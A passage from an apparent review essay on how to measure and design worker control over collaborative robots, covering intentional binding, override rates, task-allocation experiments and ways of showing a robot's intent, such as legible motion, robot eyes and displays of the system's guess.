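On average, people judged a press made alone to be 6 milliseconds late and a press followed by a tone to be 21 milliseconds late, a shift of 15 milliseconds towards the tone. They judged a tone played alone to be 15 milliseconds late and a tone after a press to be 31 milliseconds early, a shift of 46 milliseconds towards the press. Together, the shifts made the 250-millisecond gap between press and tone seem about 189 milliseconds long. When a magnetic pulse to the brain made the hand twitch before the tone, both shifts reversed and the perceived gap grew to about 308 milliseconds. Haggard and colleagues called the shortening "intentional binding" and suggested that it reflects the normal experience of agency.

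Many later studies use a quicker procedure in which people estimate the gap. Didion and colleagues, for example, offered answers from 50 to 1,000 milliseconds.

The binding effect is small and shrinks quickly as the delay between action and tone grows. In a second experiment by Haggard and colleagues, which kept the delay fixed within each block, the tone's shift fell from 97 milliseconds at a 250-millisecond delay to 11 milliseconds at a 650-millisecond delay. A robot arm may take two seconds to respond to a button, so binding is hard to use at a workbench, even if it measures what its proponents think it does.

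Researchers disagree about whether a shorter judged gap between an action and its result reflects a sense of control. In *The sense of agency in near and far space*, Kong, Vernet and Farnè (2026) reanalysed a virtual reality experiment in which people pressed a button to light a bulb, had the experimenter push their finger down on the button, or only watched. People judged the gap to be about equally short in the first two conditions, and shorter than when they only watched. If an experimenter's push has the same effect as a free choice, the shortening may come from a belief that one event causes another, from predictability, or from touch. *Age-related differences in temporal binding and the influence of action body parts* favours causal belief, since adults in their seventies showed strong shortening even when a machine moved them.

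By contrast, *The effect of electrical muscle stimulation on intentional binding* found a shift that distinguished voluntary movements from those induced by an electric current, and attributed it to intention. The results may differ because an experimenter's push does not feel like an electric current. Kong and colleagues advise caution about using binding as a proxy for agency. They also insist on comparing voluntary movement with a suitable baseline, because an estimate that is too short shows, by itself, only an error of judgement.

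By that standard, some of Didion and colleagues' evidence is weak. They had no involuntary condition and instead tested whether estimation errors differed from zero. Before testing, they also used regression to remove the effect of the gap's length, which leaves errors that average about zero over the whole data set. A value below zero therefore means that the estimate was shorter than usual in this study, but not necessarily shorter than the real gap.

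Their comparison between choosing and not choosing matters more for worker control, and it does not depend on that baseline. In some blocks people picked left or right with the arrow keys, and in others they pressed the space bar and the direction was random. The ratings differed sharply, and people mostly said they had caused the movement when they had picked its direction. The time estimates did not differ significantly, so they are a poor guide to whether a worker chose a task.

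One possible explanation, from Toida's *Forced Yet Free* (2026), is that binding concerns whether an action produced an effect, while control over a choice concerns whether the choice came from oneself. Toida's example is a magician who steers a spectator to a particular card while the spectator feels entirely free. The paper is theoretical, and the experiments it cites conflict. One found stronger binding when people had more options, and another found that choice changed only the ratings. Still, the magician example suggests that ratings can mislead too. If a screen in the assembly cell always showed part A large and in the centre, a worker might tap A every time and sincerely report having decided.

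### Counting what workers do

Behavioural measures don't rely on workers' own reports, which can be sincere but mistaken. The obvious one is the override rate, the share of the robot's choices that the worker replaces. In an invented example, three workers each complete 500 cycles in a shift and each override the robot 10 times, a rate of 2 per cent.

| | Agreement | Lack of time | Resignation |
|---|---|---|---|
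| Overrides in 500 cycles | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Cycles in which the worker wanted the other subtask | 12 | 150 | 150 |
| Share of those cycles with an override | 83% | 7% | 7% |
| Time to press the button before the robot grips | 4 seconds | 0.5 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Overrides that the robot obeyed | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

Workers who override a robot only 2 per cent of the time may have real control but seldom need it because they agree with the robot's choices. They may also have a working override button but no time to press it, or have stopped trying because pressing it rarely helped. An employer who saw only the override rate could report that workers were happy with the robot in all three cases. To tell the cases apart, a researcher has to know what each worker wanted, and should ask before the robot shows its choice, because people who have given up may come to say that they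 wanted what they got.

Some workers leave a control unused because they lack time. In Wolffgramm and colleagues' study, six of the 12 people who could edit the cobot's program said they left it alone because they had to finish a keyboard every seven and a half minutes. A low rate of use can also mean that the control doesn't do what workers need. Of the 15 people who could only pause the cobot, just three ever did so, and ten said in interviews that this option was too limited.

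Corrective inputs are smaller interventions, such as nudging the arm or pushing a joystick against its movement. They matter most in shared autonomy, where the person's input and the robot's command combine into one movement. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, write the combination as

executed command = α × robot's command + (1 − α) × person's command

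where α runs from 0 (the person steers alone) to 1 (the robot steers alone). They propose the angle between the person's command and the executed one as a proxy for part of the sense of agency, with the advantage that a computer can calculate it while the arm moves. If the person pushes straight ahead, the robot steers at a right angle to that with equal strength, and α is 0.5, the arm moves at 45 degrees to what the person asked for. At an α of 0.25 the angle is about 18 degrees.

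Like the override rate, the angle can fail to show that a person lacks control. If the person and the robot both steer straight ahead, the angle is zero even when α is 1 and the person's steering has no effect.

Idle time is the part of a cycle in which one partner waits for the other. A worker who waits 12 seconds in a cycle of 60 is idle for 20 per cent of it. The wait may be a welcome rest if the worker could have started the robot sooner or done something else, but otherwise it is a loss of control over pace. Wolffgramm and colleagues' participants often had to wait for the cobot with little else to do, and the researchers thought this partly explained the lower scores on scheduling and method.

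The best evidence of worker control is that the worker's choice changed the outcome. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a worker asks for subtask A before 60 of 100 cycles and for subtask B before the other 40. The worker gets A in 45 of the 60 cycles in which they asked for it (75 per cent) and in 10 of the 40 in which they asked for B (25 per cent). Asking for A therefore raised the chance of getting it by 50 percentage points. The difference would be 100 points with a robot that always obeyed. It would be about zero with a robot that ignored the worker and took A at random half the time, although the worker would still get their wish in about half the cycles.

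Even this measure can overstate a worker's control. A robot that takes the part nearest its gripper leaves the farther part to the worker. If that part is usually closer to the worker, and the worker asks for it for that reason, the worker will usually get what they asked for without having influenced the robot. Researchers can address this by comparing cycles with the same layout or by randomly assigning which subtask the participant should try to get.

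### Why trust and workload are different things

Many studies report trust or workload instead of control. Trust concerns what a worker expects of the robot, so a worker can trust a robot they have no power to stop or distrust one that obeys every command. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) used two established questionnaires, one designed for industrial work, and acknowledges that both rely on recall and may miss moment-to-moment changes in trust. The industrial scale had high internal consistency in that sample, but this does not make it a measure of control.

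People can feel more able to act because of a tool they do not trust. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) followed 51 daily chatbot users in three countries. Many felt more capable because of the chatbot and kept using it although they considered it unreliable. The researchers, several of them at Google, warn that feeling more capable may not lead to material gains. The parallel with line workers is loose because, unlike them, chatbot users can usually stop using the tool.

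Workload is how demanding a task is. The NASA Task Load Index, a common questionnaire, covers mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration and how well people think they did. It doesn't measure who makes the decisions. A robot that makes every decision may reduce both the workload and the worker's control. In *Fitts' List Revisited* (2025), people reported less autonomy when the robot took over positioning the tool, but the paper suggests that they valued the drop in physical and time demands. Control can also raise workload. In a study by Wolffgramm and colleagues, most participants who could speed up the cobot did so and put themselves under pressure.

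### Recurring problems of design

Even with good instruments, researchers can learn little about control from a study in which participants had no control at stake. Studies often use students in place of workers. Wolffgramm and colleagues, for example, recruited 40 students, mostly in technical subjects, and gave each a €15 gift card. Researchers can use students to test whether a novice understands a speed control, but can hardly use them to test whether an employee would dare to use it, because students don't risk annoying a supervisor or losing a job.

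Sessions are also short. The keyboard assemblers worked with the cobot for at most 45 minutes, and one said the work would be bearable for two hours but not for a whole day. The kind of resignation in the table takes longer than 45 minutes to set in. Short sessions can also understate the benefits of control, because people spend much of the time learning what the buttons do.

Experimenters often change workers' information and control at the same time. Wolffgramm and colleagues gave people with more controls extra instructions and demonstrations so they could use the controls safely. If those people then feel or perform differently, the cause could be the extra information or the extra control. To separate these causes, a study needs four groups, which get a light that shows the robot's choice, an override button, both, or neither. It needs the group with both because the light and the button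 may each be of little use without the other.

In many tasks, participants have little reason to prefer one option over another. Yang and colleagues' 21 participants watched a video and rated robots that they never used. In Didion and colleagues' first experiment, people moved a square in a direction that made no difference. The second experiment awarded points for one direction, and people with a choice took the points 99 per cent of the time, so the choice mattered but was hardly open. At a workbench, a participant who does not care whether they get subtask A or B loses nothing when the robot decides. A fairer test would give people a reason to want a particular subtask, for instance by making one part heavy, and program the robot to choose the same one.

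## Experiments on who allocates the work

Experiments on whether people want to decide how to divide tasks with a robot have produced results that seem to conflict. In one influential experiment, participants were most willing to work with a robot that allocated all the tasks itself. In three later experiments, people were more satisfied, or felt more in control, when they allocated the tasks. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what participants had to give up and what they got in return.

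### A robot that planned better than people did

Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues, in *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams* (2015), recruited 24 people around a university campus and put each in a team with a wheeled PR2 robot and an experimenter who played a human assistant. Each team built a Lego model that came in eight kits. Each kit had to be inspected and fetched, then built, which made 16 subtasks. A good plan took some thought. The people could fetch and build, but the robot could only fetch, and it took two minutes per kit, much longer than most people needed. Only one team member could use each of the two inspection stations at a time, and the team had to finish each kit within ten minutes of starting to fetch it.

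Every participant worked under three arrangements, in an order that varied from person to person:

- The participant wrote down who would do each of the 16 subtasks.
- The participant chose only their own subtasks, and the robot divided the rest between itself and the assistant.
- The robot allocated everything.

In all three conditions, the robot's scheduling program then put the subtasks in order and sent each team member a message when they could start the next one. Even a participant who allocated all the work had little say over its order or timing, so the experiment concerns only one part of worker control.

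Gombolay and colleagues told participants to make an efficient plan quickly. The robot did better on both counts:

| Average time in seconds | Robot allocates everything | Participant chooses own subtasks | Participant allocates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 30 | 108 | 315 |
| Assembly | 520 | 564 | 582 |
| Both together | 550 | 672 | 897 |

The robot's lead over a participant who planned everything was 347 seconds, with 285 from planning and 62 from faster assembly. Participants planned for three workers on blank paper, and did so only once. Gombolay and colleagues acknowledge that people might plan faster with practice. A factory could also reuse a good plan, which over 20 runs would reduce the 285 seconds to about 14 per run. Reuse would not reduce the 62 seconds, because a worse plan slows assembly in every run.

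After the three trials, participants rated how willing they would be to work with the robot again under each arrangement. They were most willing if the robot allocated all the work and least willing if they had to allocate it all themselves. Gombolay and colleagues had predicted that people would like partial control best, but the shared arrangement did not score better than the robot's on any of the 21 statements that participants rated after each trial. One participant called planning for three "a headache". Another, who preferred to allocate the work, found it "soul-sucking" to take the thinking away from workers.

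Gombolay and colleagues concluded that designers should give robots as much autonomy as possible in coordinating a team, partly because of how participants used their own authority. When participants could choose, they gave themselves 11 to 12 per cent more work, measured in time, than the robot gave them, and they tended to have the robot fetch kits for them instead of for the assistant. Gombolay and colleagues link the extra work to the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own tasks will take and overestimate how long others need. A robot with more authority could correct such errors.

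That may be right, but someone who chooses to do more building because they enjoy it is using their authority as intended, not making an error. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations because Gombolay and colleagues did not ask these participants how they had chosen.

### The same team with a human planner

A follow-up experiment replaced the robot with a person who fetched kits at the same slow pace. This co-leader pretended to plan with pen and paper while an experimenter ran the robot's scheduling program. As before, handing over the planning saved time. It took 30 seconds when the co-leader did all of it and 220 seconds when the participant did.

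Participants cared much less about who planned. Their answers differed significantly between the arrangements on only two statements, about satisfaction with the team's performance and whether the team had worked as fast as possible. Their willingness to work with the co-leader again did not differ detectably. If participants in the robot experiment had only wanted to avoid the planning work, a human planner should have pleased them about as much as a robot did.

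Gombolay and colleagues suggest that giving a robot authority over the plan improves people's opinion of it because they expect less of a robot to begin with. Their test of this idea makes the evidence look stronger than it is. It compares pairs of participants, one who worked with the robot and one who worked with the person, and the same individual appears in many pairs, so the very small p-values are unreliable. People also rated the human co-leader as more understanding and more appreciative than the robot, which may have left less room for authority over the plan to improve their opinion of the human.

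The kind of partner also affected how much work people took on. With a human co-leader, participants who chose only their own subtasks gave themselves about 11 per cent less work than the program would have given them, but with the robot they took 12 per cent more.

### Three experiments that favoured the worker

Tausch's doctoral dissertation, *Task Allocation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2021), reports an online and a laboratory experiment on how much influence workers have over allocation. It found medium to large effects on satisfaction, experienced autonomy, mental effort and process control.

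In the online experiment, 151 people imagined working in a sweet factory. Making lollipops took eight steps, and a robot could do all but one. The robot allocated the steps for some participants, the management did so for others, and the rest did it themselves. Those who allocated the steps themselves rated their autonomy at 2.9 on average, compared with about 1.5 when the management decided and 1.6 when the robot did. They were also more satisfied with the decision process and the resulting division of work.

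At the end of the imaginary day, every participant learned that the output was 10,000 lollipops, with no target to compare it with. People who had allocated the steps were more satisfied with that figure than the others, so making the decision seems to have improved their view of the result. An employer could exploit this by offering workers a choice that changes nothing important, and a satisfaction survey would not reveal it.

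In the laboratory experiment reported in *Human–robot interaction* (Tausch, Peifer and colleagues, 2022), 87 participants manufactured goods with a real robot under three conditions. Either a support system allocated the tasks, the system made an allocation that the participant could revise, or the participant allocated the tasks. Autonomy, process control and mental effort were highest when participants allocated the tasks themselves. The extra effort might be welcome in monotonous work but a burden on a line with a short cycle. Participants with no influence seem to have been less satisfied with the process. When the system was involved, satisfaction depended on how much participants trusted it. Participants preferred to decide the allocation or be able to adapt it.

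Schmidbauer, Zafari and colleagues tested factory workers in their own trade, which the previous two experiments did not. Their study, *An Empirical Study on Workers' Preferences in Human–Robot Task Assignment* (2023), involved 25 employees of an Austrian maker of electronic devices. They had worked there for six years on average, and most worked in production. The researchers set up a cobot with one of the company's own assembly processes, which consisted of 18 tasks such as placing a circuit board in a test fixture or comparing it with an order list. Either the worker or the cobot could do 13 of the tasks, so there were 8,192 (2¹³) ways to divide the work.

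In one run, the employees assigned the 13 tasks by dragging them into their own lane or the robot's lane on a screen. In the other, the researchers had assigned the tasks in advance and left the employee only four. Each employee did both runs, and about half started with each.

Eighteen of the 25 participants preferred to allocate the tasks themselves. If participants had no preference, a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur by chance about 4 per cent of the time. When they allocated the tasks, participants felt more in control and more competent, and were more satisfied with how the allocation was made. But they rated the collaboration with the robot higher when the allocation was fixed, and their satisfaction with the execution and the result did not differ between the two conditions. Physical demand was higher when they chose, as one would expect, since the fixed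 allocation left them little to do.

Four employees assigned every task they could to the robot, leaving themselves the same four tasks as in the fixed allocation. They could have chosen differently in only one of the runs, but a record of who did each task would not show this difference in control.

The others tended to keep the checking tasks, such as comparing and inspecting, for themselves and give the robot the handling. Most explained their choices by who was more competent, although Schmidbauer and colleagues had told them that the robot could do all the tasks. Workers who allocate tasks rely on their own beliefs about the robot's abilities, and telling them that it can do a task may not be enough to correct those beliefs.

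### Why the results differ

The table sets out what people compared in each experiment.

| Experiment | Who allocated when the person did not | What the person could do instead | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gombolay and colleagues, robot co-leader, 24 people | The robot's scheduling program | Choose own subtasks, or plan for the whole team | People favoured the robot's allocation |
| Gombolay and colleagues, human co-leader, 24 people | Apparently the co-leader, in fact the same program | The same | Little difference |
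| Online experiment, 151 people | The robot or the management | Divide eight imaginary steps | People were more satisfied when they decided |
| Tausch and colleagues, 87 people | A support system | Revise its allocation, or decide | People favoured deciding or revising |
| Schmidbauer and colleagues, 25 employees | The researchers, in advance | Divide 13 tasks | 18 of 25 favoured deciding |

One explanation is efficiency. Gombolay and colleagues' participants were told to work quickly, and letting the robot plan saved them nearly six minutes on a job of about fifteen. Schmidbauer and colleagues set no goals for time or quality and acknowledge that this may have given people too much freedom. The lollipop makers had no target either. Without a target, people may keep control simply because they have no reason to give it up.

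This explanation fits the pattern across the experiments, but it fits Gombolay and colleagues' own data less well. The human co-leader also saved time, yet participants showed no such preference for that arrangement. How much participants liked an arrangement was also unrelated to how long they stood idle in it (correlation 0.125). Gombolay and colleagues conclude that how smoothly the team works may matter more to satisfaction than authority does, but their measure of idleness, at least, does not support that.

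The studies also measured different things. Gombolay and colleagues asked participants about the robot's intelligence, mutual understanding and the team's performance, but not about whether they felt in control. Participants might have felt less in control under the robot's plan and still wanted to work with it again. The employees in Schmidbauer and colleagues' study likewise reported more control when they chose the allocation, but better collaboration when they did not. The two studies roughly agree on the quality of teamwork.

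Schmidbauer and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to who took part. They argue that students can only imagine an assembly job, while employees have an interest in the design of their own workplace. Gombolay and colleagues likewise caution that their students and young professionals did not fear for their livelihoods. Yet more than half of the participants in the online experiment were students, and they too were more satisfied when they decided, so inexperience in assembly cannot by itself explain a preference for letting the robot decide. Employees may still value control for reasons that students lack, such as having to keep working under the allocation.

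The options participants had probably explain more. In Gombolay and colleagues' study, participants could plan for three workers, choose their own subtasks before seeing any plan, or accept the robot's decisions. They could not change a single item in the robot's plan after seeing it. Some asked for a robot that assigns tasks but lets a bored or overwhelmed person override it. Tausch and colleagues offered participants something similar, and they liked it.

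Revising a plan can take much less time than making one. Gombolay and colleagues' participants took 315 seconds to plan all 16 subtasks, or about 20 seconds each. If changing one assignment takes as long as making one, a participant who accepts the robot's 30-second plan and changes two assignments spends 70 seconds instead of 315. This leaves out the time to read the plan and any delay that the changes cause in the assembly. Even so, a wish to avoid five minutes of planning is poor evidence that people do not want a veto.

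A veto has a weakness that full allocation by the worker lacks, because the worker starts from the system's proposal. Workers in a hurry will tend to accept it, and workers who distrust the system have to check it every time. This fits Tausch and colleagues' finding that satisfaction depended on trust whenever the system was involved.

### Order, pace and the layout of the bench

Workers can also influence a robot through their actions, without assigning it work. In *The effect of human autonomy and robot work pace on perceived workload* (2023), van Dijk, Baltrusch and colleagues had 20 people lay coloured tiles on boards with a two-armed cobot. The person filled one row of six slots and the robot filled the row opposite, and facing tiles had to match. Before placing a tile, the person had to count the letter Ts on its back, because the tile fitted only if the right answer was on top.

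When the person led, they chose which slot to fill next and the robot matched the colour opposite. These roles were reversed when the robot led. In the fast robot-led version, the robot worked one tile ahead, while in the slow version it waited for the person's tile before placing another. The arm moved at the same speed throughout. Every board took a fixed 90 seconds, so neither arrangement could produce more than the other.

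Workload ratings were lower on all five scales (mental, physical and time demand, effort and frustration) when people led than when the fast robot led. People were also quicker when leading, at 6.8 seconds per tile compared with 7.5. Choosing the next of six slots takes almost no planning, unlike dividing 16 subtasks among three workers. This difference may explain why having control reduced workload here but increased it for Gombolay and colleagues' participants.

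People who led could see from marks on the board which colour went in which slot, while people who followed had to read the colour from the robot's tile. Part of the relief from leading may therefore have come from not having to watch the robot, and signalling the robot's next tile early might have given some of the same relief without changing who led. The experiment also compared six scales between two pairs of conditions, twelve tests in all. A strict correction would require a p-value below about 0.004, and only the drop in mental demand when the person led meets that.

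People reported less mental and time demand when the robot led slowly, and placing a tile took 8.5 seconds, than when it led fast. They could not choose the pace. Workers who can choose do not necessarily pick the slower one. In Wolffgramm and colleagues' study, keyboard assemblers sped up their cobot. A worker with a quota may do the same every day, and an employer could then describe the faster pace as the worker's own choice.

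Pantano, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Influence of task decision autonomy on physical ergonomics and robot performances*, gave people control over the layout of the bench. The job was to stack fragile parts and insulating layers before a furnace fused them. The researchers had noticed that operators doing the job by hand each arranged the pieces in their own way, so they let users put the parts where they liked and used a camera to find them for the robot. The worker thus changed the robot's movements without programming it, but the division of labour stayed the same. The robot carried the parts and layers, and the person placed the spacers and removed the paper sheets.

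The 16 untrained participants felt a high degree of autonomy. Efficiency did not change, and neither did the risk of muscle and joint injury, which the researchers estimated from camera images of posture. Pantano and colleagues had expected posture to improve because they thought people would place the parts within comfortable reach. The risk remained at a medium level, so they recommend giving workers some guidelines along with the choice. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest gain or loss, so it does not establish that letting workers arrange the bench has no drawbacks.

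Pantano and colleagues' participants set up the bench before the joint work began, so making their choice did not interfere with the task. The keyboard assemblers had formal authority over much more than bench setup, but half of those who could edit the cobot's program had no time to do so. The timing of workers' control may matter as much as its extent.

### Who wrote the rule

Each experiment on allocation compares a person's decision with one that is never made by a robot alone. In Gombolay and colleagues' team, the robot's program looked for the allocation that gave the least busy member as much work as possible. It then put the subtasks in order, tried further allocations and kept the best schedule from 25 attempts. The researchers chose this rule, and participants could not change it. The rule was also fairly agreeable, because it shared out the work and produced schedules that finished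 early, as the instructions had told participants to want. One participant praised it for keeping the team leader's "ego" out of the plan.

Workers may find a rule like this less agreeable on the job, because it counts only time and would treat a minute of reaching overhead like a minute of sitting. If an employer's rule gave one worker the heavy kits day after day because they were fast with them, that worker would have a reason to object that nobody in the Lego team had. The experiments that favoured the robot's allocation therefore show that people will accept an imposed rule for a 90-minute session when it serves a goal they share. They do not test how people respond to a rule that conflicts with what they want.

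People seem to be aware that someone is behind a robot's decisions. In the online experiment, about 40 per cent of those who had read that the robot allocated the steps said afterwards that the company had done it. Participants who had not made the allocation themselves were equally dissatisfied whether the robot or management had made it. Among them, satisfaction with the process was correlated with trust in whoever had decided and with the belief that the decision rested on suitable criteria. Together, these two factors accounted for 48 per cent of the variation in satisfaction. The correlation does not establish cause, since people may think better of the criteria because they are content with the decision. But workers can judge the criteria only if someone discloses them, so the result gives employers a motive to explain even a rule they do not intend to change.

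Workers can accept the criteria without having control over them. Yang and colleagues' video study of household robots also suggests that outside control matters, since a third party's involvement in programming or operating the robot lowered the sense of agency more than the robot's autonomy did. A third party is nearly always involved in a factory, because an integrator, engineer or manager sets the rule. If the finding applies there, workers might mind a robot that acts by itself less than one that follows instructions from people they cannot reach. It may not apply, because the owner of a household robot expects to control it, while an employee already works to other people's plans.

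To isolate the effect of writing the robot's rule, an experiment would need to have workers write the rule in one condition and receive someone else's in another, with the robot applying it without asking in both. Schmidbauer and colleagues came close to this design. Their employees divided the tasks on a screen before the run, and the system then carried out that division automatically. Perceived control was considerably higher than under the fixed allocation, but the difference cannot be attributed only to who divided the tasks, because the fixed allocation also left people with different tasks.

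For a worker who faces the same rule every day, being able to override single decisions may be a poor substitute for being able to change the rule. Suppose the nearest-part rule in the assembly cell gives the worker subtask B in 300 of the 500 cycles in a shift, and the worker always prefers A. If each override takes a two-second button press, getting A every time takes ten minutes a shift. A worker who could set the rule to "the worker takes A" would get the same result by changing it once, with no overrides. An employer who saw 300 overrides could wrongly conclude that the worker was difficult.

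Explaining the rule to the worker would help them predict the 300 unwanted cycles and perhaps argue against the rule, but the explanation alone would not remove any of those cycles. Whether they can do more depends on whether they are allowed to place the parts, whether a supervisor will listen, and who can edit the program.

Workers' knowledge of the tasks is also a practical reason to involve them in writing the rule. Most employees in Schmidbauer and colleagues' study said they would have a person involved in production allocate the tasks. Four who did not want the robot to do it cited its lack of production experience. One explained that the staff had done these tasks for a long time and knew what each component demanded. An engineer writing the rule elsewhere would have to ask them for this knowledge.

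## Experiments on showing what the robot is about to do

A worker who did not write the robot's rule and cannot change it may still be able to plan around the robot's choices if they see each one in time. Showing these choices in advance, called intent disclosure, helped people coordinate with a robot in several experiments. Whether it gave them more control depended on whether the experiment left them decisions to make.

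### Five channels

An arm's motion can show its goal only after the arm starts moving, but eyes drawn on a display can turn towards a part before then. A projector can draw a mobile robot's path on the floor as soon as the robot has planned it. Augmented reality, which keeps the real surroundings in view, can show the path without a projector. NYU Tandon's *Seeing Through a Robot's Eyes* describes a smartphone version that shows a robot's goal, planned route and safety zones.

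| Channel | What it can show | Earliest moment | What it asks of the worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated motion | The goal of the current reach | Shortly after the arm starts | Watch the arm |
| Eyes on a display | A direction or a target | Before the arm starts | Look at the robot and read its gaze correctly |
| Path on the floor or in augmented reality | The route and where it ends | As soon as the robot has a plan | Keep the floor in view, or hold a phone or wear a headset |
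| Screen | The next part, the alternatives, the system's confidence | As soon as the robot has chosen | Look away from the work |
| Speech | The same, one item at a time | As soon as the robot has chosen, plus the time to say it | Hear it over the noise and wait for the end |

Long spoken messages don't suit short cycles. At 150 words a minute, "taking part A" lasts a little over a second. A sentence that names two possible objects and gives a confidence for each is about 20 words long and takes eight seconds. The whole reach in the earlier example of the gripper's path took less than two seconds.

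Information about a robot's path can also change who gives way. *Projecting Robot Navigation Paths* (2021) reports that, in earlier floor-projection studies, Watanabe and colleagues saw people near the robot step towards the wall earlier instead of stopping, and Chadalavada and colleagues saw people choose a safer path. In both cases people used the information to keep clear of the robot. This is good for safety, but the projection gave them no way to make the robot yield.

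### An arm that signals by its path

Early tests of legible motion, the exaggerated reaches derived from the Bayesian model of an observer, used online videos. In 2015, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues tested it in a shared task in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*. Eighteen people, aged 18 to 61 and mostly without a technical background, filled tea orders with a two-armed robot. The robot fetched a coloured cup and the participant collected the ingredients for that colour. Participants could start as soon as they recognised which cup the robot was reaching for.

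Each participant practised once and then did three rounds of four orders. The robot used legible motion in one round, predictable motion (the efficient path) in another, and functional motion in the remaining one. In functional motion, the robot reached the cup by whatever collision-free path the planner found.

Participants knew that the robot would take the two front cups first and then the two at the back. On the third order, they therefore had to work out which of the two back cups it was reaching for. These cups stood close together and far from the robot, so an efficient reach for either one looked much the same at first. Dragan and colleagues took their timing measurements from this third order.

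People coordinated more easily with predictable motion than with functional motion and rated the collaboration as more fluent. Legible motion did better still. All the reaches lasted equally long, and the practice round used predictable motion, so neither speed nor habit can explain the advantage of the legible reaches. The poor results for functional motion are harder to interpret, because Dragan and colleagues generated a small set of functional paths and deliberately used the least legible one. The results therefore show how badly a path planned without considering the observer can mislead people, but not how badly such paths mislead them on average.

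Some participants took the functional reaches to mean that the robot was searching or trying to deceive them, although the path came from a planner that samples positions at random. A robot that discloses nothing can thus leave people with a wrong explanation for its motion. Participants also rated the legible reaches as matching their expectations, although these were less direct by design. In a follow-up study where people did not need to work out the goal, they rated the efficient path as more predictable. Questionnaire items on predictability may therefore measure how easy the robot was to work with, which is a problem for studies that use them to show that workers can foresee what a robot will do.

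Dragan and colleagues fixed the cups and their order in advance so that the person's action would depend on the robot's and not the other way round. This made the comparison clean, but it also meant that participants always followed the robot and could not choose a cup themselves. Legible motion let them follow sooner.

### Which part of the plan to show

*Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) tested what a robot's motion should signal when it meets a person head-on in a hallway. Signalling the side on which the robot would pass was more useful for coordination than signalling only its final destination. The destination signal also led to a higher workload than strategies that adapted to the pedestrian. In a second study, the pedestrians had a distracting task. Their ratings no longer differed significantly between strategies, but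 a measure of their behaviour still showed a benefit from one of the passing-side strategies. A busy worker may therefore benefit from a signal without noticing, and a survey would miss that benefit.

*But Where Are You Going?!* (Fraune and Knepper) combines five small studies at Amazon, where robots move carts through the same warehouse aisles as people. Workers wanted to see a robot's destination as well as its immediate direction, so that they could adjust their own route. This is compatible with the result on passing sides, because workers have to choose a side when they are about to bump into a robot and an aisle when they plan a trip across the building. In the assembly cell the equivalent choice is between A and B, so the robot should show the next part.

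The Amazon workers asked for explicit signals such as blinkers, and none suggested anything like legible motion. When they acted out the robot's part, they flashed imaginary blinkers or waved towards the side they would pass on. Fraune and Knepper do not think this rules out legible motion, and people are unlikely to ask for a technique they have never seen. Still, a blinker has the advantage that it can come on before the robot turns.

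Gaze could also show where a robot arm is about to move. People direct one another's attention with their eyes, and Onnasch, Schweidler and Schmidt (2023), in *The potential of robot eyes as predictive cues in HRI*, used eye tracking to compare four designs for robot eyes that might do the same. *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction* reports a further experiment, in which 42 people tried to predict an industrial robot's target as fast as they could. Some saw abstract eyes on the robot, some saw arrows and some saw no cue. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the cues made no significant difference to trust or to how well people predicted the target, but eye tracking showed that people who saw the eyes identified the target earlier.

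With about 14 people for each type of cue, the experiment could easily have missed a modest gain in prediction. But it is also plausible that looking earlier did not lead people to act earlier. By the reasoning in the formal models, an early glance has value only if it changes what the worker does.

### Showing the system's guess about the person

In shared autonomy the robot's next action depends on what the system takes the person to want. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, studied a robot arm of the kind that assists people with limited movement. The user steers it with a joystick, and software guesses from the joystick and the camera picture which object the user is after. It then helps the arm towards that object. As in Collier and colleagues' formula, the command that reaches the arm is

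u = (1 − α)u_h + αu_r

where u_h is the human's command, u_r the robot's and α the robot's share, which here rises with the software's confidence in its guess.

Suppose the user wants a bottle on the left and the software has settled on a can on the right. Let a full push to the left be −1, a full push to the right be +1, and α be 0.6. The arm receives 0.4 × (−1) + 0.6 × 1 = 0.2, so it moves right at a fifth of full speed even though the user is pushing fully left. The software's guess depends partly on the joystick, so steady pushing can change it. If this lowers the software's confidence and α falls to 0.3, the arm receives 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 1 = −0.4 and moves left. If the software switches to the bottle, both commands point left and the arm moves at full speed.

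A user who cannot see the guess has to work all this out from the arm's drift. Belsare and colleagues asked whether it helps to show it. They recruited 25 people on a university campus, with an average age of 28, for sessions of about 75 minutes. In the shelving task, participants put drinks on an upper shelf and mustard bottles on a lower one. In the sorting task, six objects cluttered the table, and participants had to put a pasta box, a plastic bottle and a metal can into the right recycling bins, in that order. Everyone did both tasks with six interfaces, in random order, and then chose a favourite for each task:

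| Interface | What the participant saw or heard | Favourite for shelving | Favourite for sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joystick only | Nothing, and no help from the robot | 4% | 8% |
| Help without feedback | Nothing | 8% | 4% |
| Sparse speech | The name of the guessed object whenever the guess changed | 12% | 16% |
| Rich speech | The likeliest objects, with a confidence for each | 0% | 8% |
| Sparse display | A box around the guessed object on a tablet | 24% | 48% |
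| Rich display | Boxes around all the candidates, coloured and numbered by confidence | 52% | 16% |

The five versions with help used the same software to guess the participant's goal and steer, so any difference between them came from how people used the joystick. Belsare and colleagues measured alignment, the share of time in which the guess matched the participant's actual goal, and how often the guess changed during a trial. Compared with help without feedback, all four kinds of feedback improved alignment in both tasks and reduced the number of changes. The four did not differ significantly on either measure.

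Belsare and colleagues call the second measure "corrective inputs", which is slightly misleading because it counts changes in the software's guess, not pushes on the joystick. A user who pushed against the same wrong guess for the whole trial would score zero. This flaw is unlikely to explain the result, because alignment rose at the same time, but the count alone would be a poor measure of effort.

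Alignment can be perfect even when the worker has given way to the robot, and this weakness matters more outside the laboratory. The researchers had told participants which kinds of object to move and where to put them, so participants could not simply accept whatever the software marked. A worker who can choose freely may take a can because the box lights up around it and taking it is easier than overriding the arm.

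### Why the best guess was nearly enough

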